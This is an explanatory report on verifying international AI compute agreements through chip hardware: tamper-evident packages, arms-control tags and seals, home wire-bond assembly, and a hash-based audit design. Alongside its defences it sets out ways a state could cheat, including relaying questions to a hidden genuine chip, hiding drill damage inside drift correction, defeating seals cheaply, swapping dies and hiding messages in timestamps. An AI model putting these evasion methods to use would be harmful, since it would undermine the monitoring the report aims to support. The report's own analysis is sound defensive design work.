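A package that changes with age or temperature can look like one that someone has opened. Immler and colleagues tested three covers between −20 and 60 °C. After correction, the readings drifted by less than 130 units, compared with bands about 500 units wide. They also repeatedly cycled covers between damp heat at 90 °C and drying at 110 °C, and most values returned almost exactly to their starting points. The exceptions were in the folded flaps, which the team had not fixed in resin as they would be in a finished product.

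The correction a chip uses for ordinary drift also compensates for some tampering. Immler and colleagues expect an attacker to work at the temperature at which the chip was enrolled, because none of the correction is then needed for temperature changes and all of it can compensate for damage from a drill.

Under the permanent shutdown that Tuyls and colleagues propose, even a rare error would disable a working chip for good. Maringer and Hiller give typical targets of one key failure per million starts or per billion. If a treaty covered a million chips and each restarted once a day, about one chip would be lost every day at the first target and one every three years at the second. Each loss would look like tampering to the verifier, and a prover who had really tampered with a chip could blame the error rate.

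Some proposals might not survive the packaging process. *Nanoelectromechanical Systems (NEMS) for Hardware Security in Advanced Packaging* suggests identifying a package by the natural frequencies of tiny vibrating structures, and using materials that change shape permanently when heated. It also warns that moulding and soldering could damage such small structures.

### Relaying the question to a genuine chip

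The prover may be able to cheat without tampering with a chip. It could keep an untouched verification chip in a back room, connected to an accelerator that does only permitted work, while a device in the data centre forwards the verifier's questions to that chip. The verifier would still see matching fingerprints and valid signatures.

The usual defence against a relay is to time the reply, because relaying adds delay. A signal in a cable covers about 200 metres in a microsecond, so a verifier who can time replies to the nearest microsecond could notice a relay more than about 100 metres away, but not a closer one. A SHIELD check takes a second or two, which is long enough to forward the question to another continent. InterPUF's races last about two nanoseconds, which would leave almost no time for a relay, but they take place inside the package, where a distant verifier cannot time them.

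Putting the verification chip and its accelerator under one cover would help more. The key would then depend on a package containing both, and a prover would have to get through the mesh to separate them.

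## The case for tags and seals from arms control

Even if the verification chip had no cover, an inspector at the data centre could expose a relay by finding the chip beside its accelerator, unplugging the outside network and having the chip sign a random number. But a correct signature would not show that the die was still in the package both sides had examined before delivery, with nothing added. Showing that requires a tag on the package that the prover can neither copy nor move to another chip.

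Arms control inspectors have marked and sealed objects belonging to other states for decades. Many of the tags and seals they use are pieces of plastic, metal or optical fibre with no electronics, so each side can take samples apart and see everything in them. Using these would not require the prover to accept a radio in every package, as SHIELD dielets would, or the chip's designer to change the silicon. A tag also protects the prover during delivery, because the prover's staff can check that the chips that arrive are the ones its inspectors saw at the plant.

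Tags also make small inspections useful. Suppose a treaty allows 100,000 verification chips and the parties make exactly 100,000 tags. Any chip in service without a valid tag is then a violation, so inspectors who find one don't have to count the rest. If the prover has swapped 100 chips, inspectors who check 1,000 at random have a 63% chance of finding at least one. If it has swapped 10, the chance is about 10% per visit and about a third over four visits.

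### Tags built for missiles

The United States developed high-security tags in the 1980s for START, a treaty with the Soviet Union that limited long-range nuclear missiles. Some missiles were mobile, so inspectors could not count them all in one place. A tag on each rocket motor would have marked it as allowed by the treaty.

*US START TID Development Program* (Fuller, 2006) is an account by someone who managed part of the work for the US Energy Department. The designers assumed that the other side had an unlimited budget, that inspectors would not be present continuously, and that the technology would have no hidden features. The same assumptions would apply to a verification chip in a prover's data centre. One national laboratory developed each device and another tried to defeat it. Sandia built the first tag, and Livermore, another nuclear weapons laboratory, defeated it in about 1988.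 After six years and about $30 million, two devices had survived: an improved version of Sandia's reflective particle tag, and an ultrasonic tag that reads an object's own structure. The Defense Department made multiple copies and began training inspectors.

The treaty that the two countries signed in July 1991 included neither tag and let each country make and apply its own identifiers. Fuller thinks one or both governments may have found the tags too complicated or intrusive, or American officials may have given them up for political reasons. Under the US State Department's *Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol*, inspectors had the right to read the identifiers on mobile missiles. The equipment list in the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8* included a roll of tamper-indicating tape for each inspector. New START, the 2010 treaty, also tracked mobile missiles by their identifiers,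 according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. The missile treaties show that rivals will let each other read marks on their weapons, but not that they will accept high-security tags.

### How the two missile tags work

*Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components* (Tolk, 1992) explains the principles behind the particle tag, which came from Don Bauder at Sandia. A counterfeiter with the same technology can copy any pattern made to a specification, any flat pattern and any surface feature. A random three-dimensional pattern is the hardest to copy. Sandia therefore mixed flakes of hematite, a shiny iron ore, into clear resin and painted the mixture onto the object. The resin should break into small pieces if someone tries to peel the tag off.

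To read the tag, an inspector lights it from one direction and photographs the flakes that reflect light into the camera. When the lamp moves, a different set of flakes lights up, which a flat photograph of the tag could not imitate. Software then removes the background, aligns the new image with the old one, subtracts one from the other and measures the remaining light. Tolk reports that experienced people can match the images by eye but would miss the small differences in a careful counterfeit.

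Gonzales, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication*, tested a newer method on 4,932 images of 244 tags. Their software finds thousands of small features in each image, looks for them in the reference image, and checks whether a slight shift and rotation would align the two images. When both images showed the same tag under the same lamp, 45% of the features matched on average, and the lowest figure was 3.28%. For all other pairs, the average was 0.02% and the highest was 0.46%. Moving the lamp changed the image as much as changing the tag. With a further check on alignment, the software accepted all 1,005 true matches and made no false match in more than a million comparisons. But nobody had tried to forge these tags, and the software could not yet detect a change to a small part of a tag.

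The ultrasonic tag adds nothing to the object. A probe sends sound into the material, and the echoes from irregularities below the surface serve as the fingerprint. The laboratories made imitation American and Soviet missile skins to test it on. Fuller later rated features buried inside an object among the most secure.

### Seals that inspectors use now

Seals have had far more use than high-security tags. The IAEA adopted its metal seal, a modified version of one from the US tax service, in 1966, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013). An inspector loops a wire through the lid of a container and closes the ends inside a coin-sized metal cap. The inside of the cap has random scratches and smears of solder, which staff photograph beforehand. Months or years later, an inspector cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna, where staff compare it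 with the photograph. They check about 20,000 seals a year this way, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011).

Inspectors can check other seals on the spot. The COBRA seal uses a loop of many thin plastic fibres instead of wire. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, and light shone through the rest makes a pattern that an inspector can photograph. The latest version the handbook describes also has reflective particles in its plastic body, so Sandia's idea did reach inspectors, though on containers rather than missiles. For spent nuclear fuel under water, the IAEA uses bolts with metal discs set inside at random, which an inspector reads with ultrasound. Removing a bolt breaks part of it. The IAEA says these seals can last for decades.

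The IAEA is now replacing the metal seal with one made of aluminium and polycarbonate, with unique patterns etched into its parts. The IAEA says the new seal can be attached without tools and needs no battery. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the inspector's reader takes three photographs when the seal is attached and compares them with new photographs at each visit. In August 2025 the IAEA reported that the change was still gradual. A new electronic seal, which can replace an older fibre-optic one, was in use at eight facilities in four states.

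Another design, from Sandia, exists only as a prototype. It contains coloured beads soaked in a chemical that turns permanently brown when damage lets air in. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the stain is obvious within 24 hours, so an inspector would not have to judge whether a faint scratch mattered.

### A particle tag on a chip package

One way to adapt the particle tag is to mix the flakes into the moulding compound. But the compound is black, so a camera would see only the flakes at the surface. Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues (2014), in *Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags*, give the flakes' average size as about 80 micrometres, three or four times the width of a typical bond wire, and a packaging engineer would not want hard flakes that size pressing on the wires. Adding a patch after moulding would be easier:

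1. Plant staff lightly roughen the package, wipe it with alcohol and spread the mixture over the top and one edge through a stencil. An ultraviolet lamp hardens it in a few minutes.
2. Each side photographs the patch with its own reader, under every lamp. Both sides sign the images together with the chip's identity number, and each keeps a copy.
3. Inspectors later photograph the patch in the data centre and compare the result with their own copy.
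4. They take a few chips home at random and examine the patches under a microscope. Tolk thinks that the prospect of this would deter most attackers.

Smartt and colleagues built a reader that works from about 10 centimetres away and takes its pictures in about a second. It accepts a tag if at least 5% of the features match, a threshold they call arbitrary. In their test on two tags, 8% to 36% of features matched between images of the same tag, and almost none matched between images of different tags. *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication* (Merkle, Horak and colleagues, 2010) reports 1,543 trials with an earlier reader. Poor alignment never caused a failure, but the system failed in 14% of trials, mostly because it could not read the printed label. At that rate, a batch of 1,000 chips would need about 140 repeats.

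Size is a bigger problem, because the reader images an area 15 millimetres square, while a small security chip's package may be only 5 millimetres square, a ninth of the area. If a full-size tag had 4,500 flakes, the chip would have room for 500, and only some of those would light up under each lamp. Smaller flakes would help, but the reader cannot resolve anything below about 12 micrometres. A forger would still have a hard job, because the tolerances that Smartt and colleagues estimate for their reader would require each copied flake to be within about 3.4 micrometres of the right place and 6 degrees of the right angle.

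An accelerator's package has more room, but a heat sink or a water-cooled plate covers most of it. If 700 watts had to pass through 0.3 millimetres of ordinary resin on a lid 50 millimetres square, the lid would be about 420 °C hotter than the cooler, assuming a typical conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree. The iron ore would reduce this difference, but not by enough. The patch would have to go on the rim of the package, or inspectors could seal the cooler's screws. A small verification chip uses little power and can usually do without a heat sink, so its top would stay visible.

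Soldering a chip to a board typically heats the chip to about 250 °C. Merkle and colleagues found that Sandia's original resin softens at 50 °C and decomposes above 400 °C. The patch would probably survive soldering, but the flakes might move while the resin was soft. They tested how well the mixtures stuck to surfaces, including chips and circuit boards, only up to 71 °C. The two sides could apply the patch after soldering, but then they would have to supervise the board factory as well as the packaging plant. Many chips also run hotter than 50 °C in normal use, so a treaty would need a resin that softens at a higher temperature.

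Many board factories then wash off soldering residue, and technicians may wipe or scrape the chip during repairs. Tolk suggests a clear coating to protect against moisture and abrasion. Smartt and colleagues describe the tags as stable through rough handling and years of service, but the verifier must still decide whether a small scratch is a sign of tampering. If it treats every scratch as tampering, it will make false accusations, and if it ignores scratches, an attacker can make one to hide a repair. Merkle and colleagues were still developing software to tell accidental damage from a cut or missing piece.

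The patch also protects only the part of the package it covers. The IAEA tells its inspectors to examine the container and the wire as well as the seal, because someone can cut through the side of a sealed box. An attacker could likewise get into a chip package from underneath and leave the patch intact. Extending the patch over the edge of the package and onto the circuit board would help, because an attacker would have to break it to lift the chip.

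### The package's own texture

Inspectors might not need to add a tag, because every moulded package already has a slightly different surface. In 2020 Dhanuskodi, Li and Holcomb described Counterfoil, a system that photographs the texture of the moulding compound with inexpensive cameras and records its features under a digital signature. A buyer can then photograph the chip and compare it with the signed record. The method needs no extra circuitry, so it would work on chips already in production. The IAEA has similarly used lasers to identify uranium cylinders by irregularities in their surfaces.

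This should work well against counterfeiters who sell used chips as new, since copying each package separately would cost more than the chips are worth. It is weaker against a state because, by Bauder's principle, a skilled adversary can copy any surface feature. Fuller's programme studied several tags that also relied on random surface features, and all of them had trouble withstanding the environment. On a chip, cleaning or thermal paste could damage or hide the texture.

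### Tamper evidence for AI hardware

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that AI hardware should meet a standard of tamper evidence like the IAEA's, since requiring it to be tamper-proof is unrealistic. The paper rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use and finds that those a treaty would need most, such as counting computation on the chip, are the least mature. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately. They contrast this with having chips report their own location, since anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake the reports. A tag would suit such visits because it would let inspectors recognise each chip from the previous visit, and a stolen key would not help anyone forge it.

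### How easily people defeat seals

The main evidence against this approach comes from a team at Los Alamos, another US nuclear weapons laboratory, that spent 15 years attacking seals. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, summarises its detailed work on 244 designs, from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones, including some in nuclear use. The team counted a seal as defeated if someone could remove it and put it or a copy back without the normal inspection noticing. They defeated all 244, using tools that almost anyone could get. The figures are for the fastest attack on each seal, by one well-practised person:

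| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same type | $0.62 | $0.09 |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Seal prices varied by a factor of 10,000, but each extra dollar added only 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat one.

These results are alarming, but much of the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The team put only 7% of its 393 attacks through rigorous blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals, and another 7% through informal ones. For 52%, a demonstration or briefing convinced the users, and for the other 34%, the team relied on its own judgement. The attacks also had to get past only the usual inspection, which is often much less demanding than matching thousands of reflections under several lamps.

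Johnston's remedies are encouraging for a treaty. His team found simple, cheap countermeasures to 60% of the attacks, usually changes in how people install and inspect the seals. He recommends training inspectors on samples of attacked seals, which the two sides could easily prepare for chips. He also sees a basic flaw in ordinary seals: they must preserve the evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to erase it. His team built nearly two dozen prototypes that instead store information that disappears when someone tampers with the seal. Covers that derive a key from their own structure use much the same principle.

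### What designers and inspectorates reply

The IAEA's handbook stresses that its seals are meant to detect access, not prevent it. It also says that an independent entity checks every seal the agency authorises for vulnerabilities, and that this ensures weaknesses are mitigated. This answers the complaint that nobody tests the seals, but outsiders cannot tell from the handbook how hard the assessors tried. Tolk writes that nobody has demonstrated a practical way to copy a properly designed particle tag. Tolk worked at Sandia, which invented the tag, so Fuller's account of rival laboratories attacking each other's devices is better evidence. But that programme kept many details secret, especially those of successful attacks, and a Chinese verifier could not rely on secret American tests.

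An article from the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, criticises the IAEA for adopting seals designed for use inside the United States with only very minor changes. A seal for domestic use mainly has to stop a dishonest employee, while an IAEA seal may have to withstand tampering by the government that owns the building. Using commercial tamper tape on a treaty's chips would repeat the mistake. Fuller's group initially concluded that no commercial device was secure enough for missiles.

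Even an imperfect tag can make large-scale cheating expensive. Tolk suggests that designers should sometimes assume an adversary willing to spend several million dollars to copy one tag. Hiding 1,000 swapped verification chips would cost $1 billion if each tag cost $1 million to copy, but only $90 at the nine cents that Johnston gives for repeating a typical attack. Nobody will know where in that range a chip tag falls until hostile teams have tried to copy and transfer real ones, preferably after the tags have been through soldering and a year or more of heat.

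### Tampering before the tag goes on

A tag, like an enrolment record, gives no evidence of anything that happened before someone applied it, so tags should go on only after both sides have finished their supervision and tests.

A tag can keep earlier inspections useful, because it lets an inspector tell years later which package an old X-ray shows. Suppose both sides X-ray and tag every chip in 2028, and a laboratory finds a new kind of Trojan in a spare chip in 2032. The two sides could then search the old X-rays for the same feature and use the tags to find the suspect chips in the prover's data centres.

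## The case for assembling chips at home with wire bonds

A state that packages a chip itself knows what happened to it before the tag went on. It could buy finished wafers or tested dies, then cut, wire and seal them in a guarded building with its own staff, so that no foreign contractor handled a loose die. Doing this for accelerators would mean building an advanced packaging industry, but a small verification chip may need fewer than a hundred connections, and wire bonding, one of the oldest processes in the industry, can supply them.

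Bell Laboratories invented the wire bonder in 1957, and the American company Kulicke & Soffa sold the first commercial one two years later, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Technology Advances, Shortages Seen For Wire Bonders* (2022). Early machines needed so many operators that North American chipmakers began moving assembly to Asia in the 1960s. Modern machines are automatic, which removes much of the reason for moving. They also work well for small batches of different chips, because switching to a different die requires only a new program. Over 80% of all packages use wire bonding, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Wirebonding Is Here To Stay*.

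### How a bonder makes a connection

In the commonest method, ball bonding, the machine feeds a thin wire through a hollow needle:

1. A spark melts the tip of the wire into a tiny ball.
2. The needle presses the ball onto a pad on the die and vibrates about 60,000 times a second. The pressure and friction make atoms of the two metals mix, which joins them.
3. The needle rises, draws the wire across in a loop, presses it onto a contact on the base and breaks it off.

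Copper is the cheapest wire, but bonders must work it in a mixture of nitrogen and hydrogen to keep oxygen out. A small line could avoid this by using gold. A chip with 74 wires, each two millimetres long, would need about 1.4 milligrams of gold, worth well under a dollar. The line could also use wedge bonding, which presses the side of the wire down without forming a ball and can join aluminium wire to aluminium pads at room temperature.

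### What a small line needs

Assembly can be done in a much less clean room than wafer fabrication. Plants commonly bond wires in ISO class 7 rooms, which allow up to 352,000 particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic metre of air, 100 times the limit for class 5. The room can also be small. *ATLAS silicon module assembly and qualification tests at IFIC Valencia* (2007) describes a room of about 75 square metres, with humidity below 50%, where a Spanish laboratory assembled sensors for a particle detector.

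A line also needs a saw, a machine to place dies, a wire bonder, equipment to apply and harden epoxy, an X-ray machine and a tester. The whole line would probably cost a few million dollars, though guards and security clearances for staff might cost more over time. Prices for small jobs give a better idea of the running costs. *Chip-on-Board Packaging Progress* (Ansell, 2026) reports that the chip service wafer.space charges $1,500 to mount and wire 1,000 dies, or $1.50 each. In an example from *Wire Bonding*, by the design-software company Altium, a batch of 100 chips with 21 wires each costs $1,615, including their circuit boards.

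Physics laboratories publish their bonding speeds because they wire thousands of detector parts themselves. *LDMX* (2025), the design report for a dark-matter experiment, gives 1,368 bonds in about 15 minutes. At that speed, a chip with 74 wires would take about 49 seconds and 100,000 chips would take one machine 56 days, not counting loading and repairs, which can add a lot of time. *Assembly development for the Simons Observatory focal plane readout module* (2022) reports roughly 20 hours for about 8,000 bonds, including repairs, or one every nine seconds. At that rate, the same 100,000 chips would take more than two years.

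### Small lines that work, and one that struggled

The largest laboratory project plans to build one product on several small lines. *Status and Plans for the CMS High Granularity Calorimeter Upgrade Project* (2021) describes six centres that would make about 27,000 detector modules in two years, each producing more than ten a day. *Construction and commissioning of CMS CE prototype silicon modules* (2020) had given the planned rate as 24 a day, but the pilot centre, at a Californian university, had managed six because the glue took so long to harden.

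Such work can be done well. For an earlier detector, *CMS Inner Tracker Detector Modules* reports that the robots placed parts inaccurately on fewer than 1% of more than 1,500 modules. Newer procedures do worse at first. In *Mitigating Sensor Cracking using the Interposer Strategy* (2026), all 56 modules with wire-bond records passed the wire-bond checks, but only 85% of modules passed the full set of mechanical checks. The failures tended to occur where the team had changed the procedure, and losses from one common mistake fell as staff gained experience.

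Wire-bonding skill is harder to buy than the machines. *The Design, Construction, Operation and Performance of the Belle II Silicon Vertex Detector* (2022) reports that each assembly site had to find its own settings for the power, duration and pressure of each bond and the shape of the wire loop. A new national assembly line would have to do the same.

Russia had to learn chip packaging quickly after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and foreign companies stopped supplying the processor designer Baikal Electronics, which had already been trying out packaging at a plant in Kaliningrad. Tom's Hardware's *Half of Russian-made chips are defective* cites sources of the newspaper Vedomosti who said that more than half of the batches packaged in Russia were defective and blamed badly adjusted equipment and unskilled staff. One source said that Russia could package a small number of processors, but that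 defects multiplied in series production. Meduza's *Half the processors made by Russian computer chipmaker Baikal Electronics are reportedly defective* (2024), which relies on the same newspaper, adds that Baikal's chief executive admitted the lack of capacity but called defects normal. Processors of this kind usually need flip-chip packages, so a small wire-bonded chip should be easier to package. But a treaty line with similar losses would produce more scrap than working chips, and its staff would have to account for every piece.

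Other countries are building packaging lines with less urgency. Tampere University's *1,300 Square Meters of Cleanroom Space at Hervanta Campus* (2025) describes a planned Finnish pilot line for developing and packaging chips. Construction could start as early as spring 2026. The Philippines has packaged chips for decades without a large wafer industry.

### Open-source chips in simple packages

Hobbyists and students can now order a batch of their own chips, wired and ready to use. Services that sell them combine many customers' designs on one wafer, called a shuttle, to share the cost. wafer.space priced its first run at $7,000 for 1,000 bare dies, or $8,500 with wiring and packaging (CNX Software, *wafer.space lets you design your custom silicon just for $7 per die*, 2025).

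According to Ansell, who works on wafer.space, staff glued each die in the first batch by hand to a small circuit board. An operator programmed the bonder from a diagram, and the bonder used a camera to adjust each bond to the die's actual position. The machine then made all 74 connections, and staff covered the die and wires with epoxy and baked the epoxy until it hardened. The chips from one design, by the education project Tiny Tapeout, passed their factory test. In another run, the German institute IHP made the wafers and the company Swissbit packaged the chips (Tiny Tapeout, 2026).

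These projects come close to what a state would need for a simple signing chip. wafer.space uses a 180-nanometre process with an open design kit, so a state could publish the chip's design, including its layout. But the services are fragile. Tiny Tapeout cancelled one of its runs after Efabless, the company that had arranged them, shut down. Wingate (2025), in *Community Progress on Chip-on-Board Packaging Strategy*, reports that companies willing to bond small batches are also hard to find, which is a reason for a state to own its own bonding line.

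### What the package can carry

A die three millimetres square has room for about 260 pads in a single row around its edge at the usual spacing of 40 to 45 micrometres. Common wire-bonded packages have 50 to 80 wires. Kulicke & Soffa told Semiconductor Engineering that some have more than 2,000 wires, but designers often switch to flip chip once they need hundreds.

Speed is a stricter limit. Bond wires are one to five millimetres long, while solder bumps are a tenth of a millimetre or less, according to *Millimeter-Wave Propagation within a Computer Chip Package* (2018). Wires resist rapid changes in current. This property, called inductance, is about one nanohenry per millimetre of wire. For a signal at 100 million cycles a second, a two-millimetre wire adds an impedance of about 1.3 ohms, which hardly matters on a typical 50-ohm line. A modern network link at 100 gigabits a second uses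 frequencies up to about 27 billion cycles a second, at which the same wire adds about 330 ohms and blocks most of the signal. The claim in a US workshop report, *NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report* (2023), that "Wire bonds don't support high frequency signals" is right for the links between accelerators but too strong for moderate speeds.

Wire bonds also have to bring power in at the edge of the die. Trimpl and Yun (2009), in *Demonstration of fine pitch FCOB (Flip Chip on Board) assembly*, explain that it is difficult to spread the current from the edge across the circuits, whereas solder bumps deliver it over the whole die. An accelerator that draws 700 watts at 0.8 volts needs 875 amps. If each wire carried half an amp, the chip would need 1,750 wires to bring the current in and as many again to take it out. Epoxy over the die also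 keeps a heat sink away from it, although a few watts of heat can escape through the base.

A wire-bonded chip is easier to attack than a flip chip in one respect, because acid can dissolve the epoxy and expose the die's circuit side and pads while leaving it working. An attacker could then touch any pad with fine needles, including test pads that the plant had left unconnected. A flip-chip die keeps its pads against the substrate, although lasers can get in through its bare back. Designers of a wire-bonded chip could cover its circuit side with the coating that Tuyls and colleagues developed.

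Of the kinds of verification chip that Petrie and Aarne and others discuss, the slow ones fit this package best:

| Verification chip | Suits wire bonding? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chip that signs occasional reports | Yes | Few pins, little data, little heat |
| Monitor that measures an accelerator's power use | Yes | Slow signals |
| Chip that hashes logs or small samples of traffic | Yes | Moderate data rate |
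| Chip that repeats part of the accelerator's work | Doubtful | Needs fast access to the accelerator's memory |
| Network controller at 800 gigabits a second | No | Links too fast for the wires |
| Chiplet beside the accelerator on an interposer | No | Thousands of tiny bumps, and a place in someone else's package |
| Block on the accelerator's main die | No | Has no package of its own |

Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor to be able to check the work of one of the 192 processing units in Nvidia's Blackwell chip. If Blackwell uses 1,000 watts, a chip with 1/192 of its computing power might use about five watts. A wire-bonded package could handle that heat, but probably not the flow of data.

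A designer could have a fast chip hash the traffic and a slow, home-assembled chip sign the hashes. But the slow chip would sign whatever the fast one sent it, so the treaty parties would still have to trust the fast chip. They would also have to trust the equipment that taps the optical fibre, which needs a sophisticated processor to turn light into bits. Cankaya writes that securing the supply of such processors takes years and expensive infrastructure, even when only one state has to trust them.

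### Two states and the same chip

Suppose states A and B have agreed to monitor each other's AI data centres. In B's data centres, B is the prover and A is the verifier. Both states buy the dies from a foundry in a third country, and the only question is who packages them.

| Who packages the chips for B's data centres | What A gains and still lacks | What B gains and still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A, at home | Knows that each package contains a die from its own stock and nothing else. Lacks proof that the foundry followed the design, and control after delivery | Gains nothing. Lacks any assurance against a hidden die or altered wires |
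| B, at home | Gains nothing. Lacks any assurance that B used the genuine dies or left their inputs alone | Knows that A has added nothing to the package. Lacks proof that the die itself has no backdoor |

In A's data centres the roles are reversed, so each state would ideally package every chip in both countries. Home assembly gives only the state that does it a reason to trust the chips.

The packager may also gain control over who can approve software updates. Aarne and Petrie suggest using assembly to load the public keys of the states that must approve updates, so a state that packaged the chips alone could leave out the other's key.

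Home assembly is best used for chips that never leave the state that relies on them. A needs a device in its own capital to check the signatures that arrive from B, and another to guard the key with which it signs certificates. B has no reason to care how A packages these chips. A few dozen would be enough, which a university line could assemble in a day, and a compromise of any one of them could undermine A's whole system. Home assembly alone does not quite meet Cankaya's standard, under which the relying state must also fabricate the chip at home. The United States and China could both do that for a slow chip on an older process, but most other states could not.

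A state that has to buy dies abroad could buy FPGAs and configure them at home. Petrie and Aarne point out that FPGAs may be easier to inspect because their structure is regular, and that buyers can vary the configuration without changing its function, which makes many hardware Trojans impractical. The foundry would not know which part of the die would hold the key.

### Letting the prover package and the verifier sample

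As a compromise, each state could package the chips it will rely on, and the data centre could install chips from both states so that they check each other. But B would still have a chip from A's plant beside its accelerators, and would have to control everything that left that chip.

The other compromise starts from a single wafer that both states have tested. An illustrative version, with 1,200 good dies for B's data centres, might go like this:

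1. Both states attend the wafer test. They record the public key that each die derives from its silicon fingerprint, and then permanently close the test circuits.
2. They watch the plant cut up the wafer. Each state takes 100 loose dies, chosen at random, to examine at home.
3. B packages the other 1,000 in its own plant, without foreign inspectors.
4. A picks 50 of the finished packages at random and takes them home to open.
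5. The two states X-ray the remaining 950 together, in B's country, and check that each one signs with the recorded key.

B does the packaging because A could spy using a single package. If A packaged the chips and hid a spying die in one of the 1,000 packages, B would have only a 5% chance of picking that package in a sample of 50. B would usually need to alter more chips to cheat. If B altered 100 packages to hide a big training run, A's sample of 50 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. If B altered only five, the chance would fall to about 23%, so the arrangement works best for limits on training.

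The recorded keys would reveal a swapped die even in packages that A does not open, but not a hidden second die, so every package is X-rayed.

If the test circuits are closed before packaging, B cannot run a full scan test afterwards. This is tolerable for a slow chip, because a broken wire usually shows up as a pin that doesn't respond, and B can throw the chip away. B would still need to record each discarded chip, because an unrecorded genuine die could be used to answer A's questions from another building.

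Such records are already normal in careful assembly work. *Production, Quality Assurance and Quality Control of the SiPM Tiles* (2025), about another dark-matter detector, describes a database that lists every component, tracks each unit through every stage and limits staff access by job. An assembly line for treaty chips could use the same method.

### Imported machines and materials

A country that assembles chips at home usually relies on foreign machines. In 2022 Kulicke & Soffa, now run from Singapore, had more than 60% of the market for wire bonders, and ASM Pacific, also based there, had more than 20%. Twelve other companies shared the rest. The industry is small. Kulicke & Soffa's revenue was $199.6 million in the quarter that ended on January 3, 2026 (Kulicke and Soffa, 2026). When demand jumped in 2021, buyers waited around ten months for many types of bonder.

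An imported bonder is a smaller security risk than an imported die, because an X-ray will show a wire that the bonder puts in the wrong place. The newest machines have extra sensors, machine-learning software and connections to factory networks, any of which could reveal what the plant was making. A guarded line could use an older model and keep it offline.

Lead frames, the metal bases of many packages, and moulding compound contain no electronics. Japanese companies make much of the world's supply of both, so the main danger is an embargo. A state can prepare for one by storing spares, although moulding compound has a limited shelf life even in cold storage. The method Ansell describes needs only a circuit board and liquid epoxy in place of these materials. Such a simple chip also doesn't need a large commercial tester for its final check. Tiny Tapeout's factory test, for example, makes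 the chip count upward in binary on a row of lights.

The dies are the hardest part to replace. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC made almost all the processors of the Russian chip designers Baikal and MCST, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). Tom's Hardware reports that foreign suppliers also refused to ship about 300,000 processors that they had already made and packaged for Baikal. Even with a perfect packaging plant in Kaliningrad, Baikal would have had no dies to package until it found another foundry.

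A state that wanted only a small verification chip could buy its wafers early. A 200-millimetre wafer has room for more than 1,000 dies of the largest size wafer.space offers, so 100 wafers, which fit in four standard carriers, would supply 100,000 chips. But if someone later found a flaw in the design, as the contestants did with Raspberry Pi's RP2350, every stored die would have it.

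## The case for not sharing chips at all

A state that assembles its chips at home has good reason to trust them, but its rival does not. In a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, Cankaya accepts this limit. Cankaya proposes that each state run its own devices on the same data and that the two sides compare the results. The paper also recommends that researchers "strongly" lower the priority of building processors that two rival states must both trust.

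The argument rests on how hard it is to prove that a chip has no Trojan or other vulnerability. An inspector who finds nothing may have used the wrong method, as with changes to dopants. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". Cankaya also says that nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have failed with anything more complex than extremely minimal chips. Cankaya therefore concludes that a state should trust only processors it has made and assembled itself. Packaging is part of the reason. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) includes die substitution in the package among the attacks that nobody can patch once a chip is in service.

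Cankaya also wants a system that states could add to existing AI hardware within weeks or months. It should cost less than 10% of the hardware's price, and ideally less than 1%. A jointly supervised chip would take much longer.

### Parts that both sides can inspect

The two states still have to share some parts, because their devices must receive the same data. Cankaya limits these to simple optical parts. A splitter copies a signal from one optical fibre into two. The simplest kind is made of glass fibres fused together, with no electronics. A one-way link has a laser but no light sensor at the sending end, and a sensor but no laser at the receiving end.

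Inspectors can check a fused splitter under a microscope. If a full check would destroy the part, staff can fit a spare and send the original to a laboratory. Someone could still hide electronics in the splitter's housing, but tampering would be much easier to detect than in a chip. A splitter should contain no circuits, so any wiring on an X-ray would be evidence of tampering.

### One hash, from the network to the verdict

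Suppose state A is checking state B's data centre. The system records B's network traffic as hashes, short cryptographic fingerprints that do not reveal the data. Cankaya's design would handle one hash roughly like this:

1. An AI model in B's data centre answers a user. The answer leaves the servers as light in a fibre, and a splitter sends a copy to a hasher, a small device that A supplied. B keeps its own copy of the data.
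2. A's hasher computes the hash of a fixed batch of network traffic. It adds no timestamp, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message.
3. Another splitter gives B a copy of the hash. B computes the hash of its own data and checks that the two match.
4. The hash passes through a re-timer that B supplied. The re-timer converts the light to an electrical signal and then sends out fresh light on its own schedule. This removes any message hidden in the timing or wavelength of the original light.
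5. A splitter returns a copy of the fresh signal to A's hasher, which checks that B has not changed the hash. Both states store it.
6. Later, A picks this hash at random and asks to audit it. The request travels through a one-way link into a sealed room in B's data centre, which holds at least three computers: one from A, one from B and one from a third party.
7. B gives the computers the original data, the AI model and the settings it used. Each computer checks that the data produces the stored hash, reruns the model to see if it gives the same answer, and checks the work against the treaty's rules.
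8. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short verdict leaves the room through another re-timer, with a copy for each side. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

A does not have to check many hashes. If 3,000 random checks find no violations, A can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the work broke the rules, whatever the size of the data centre.

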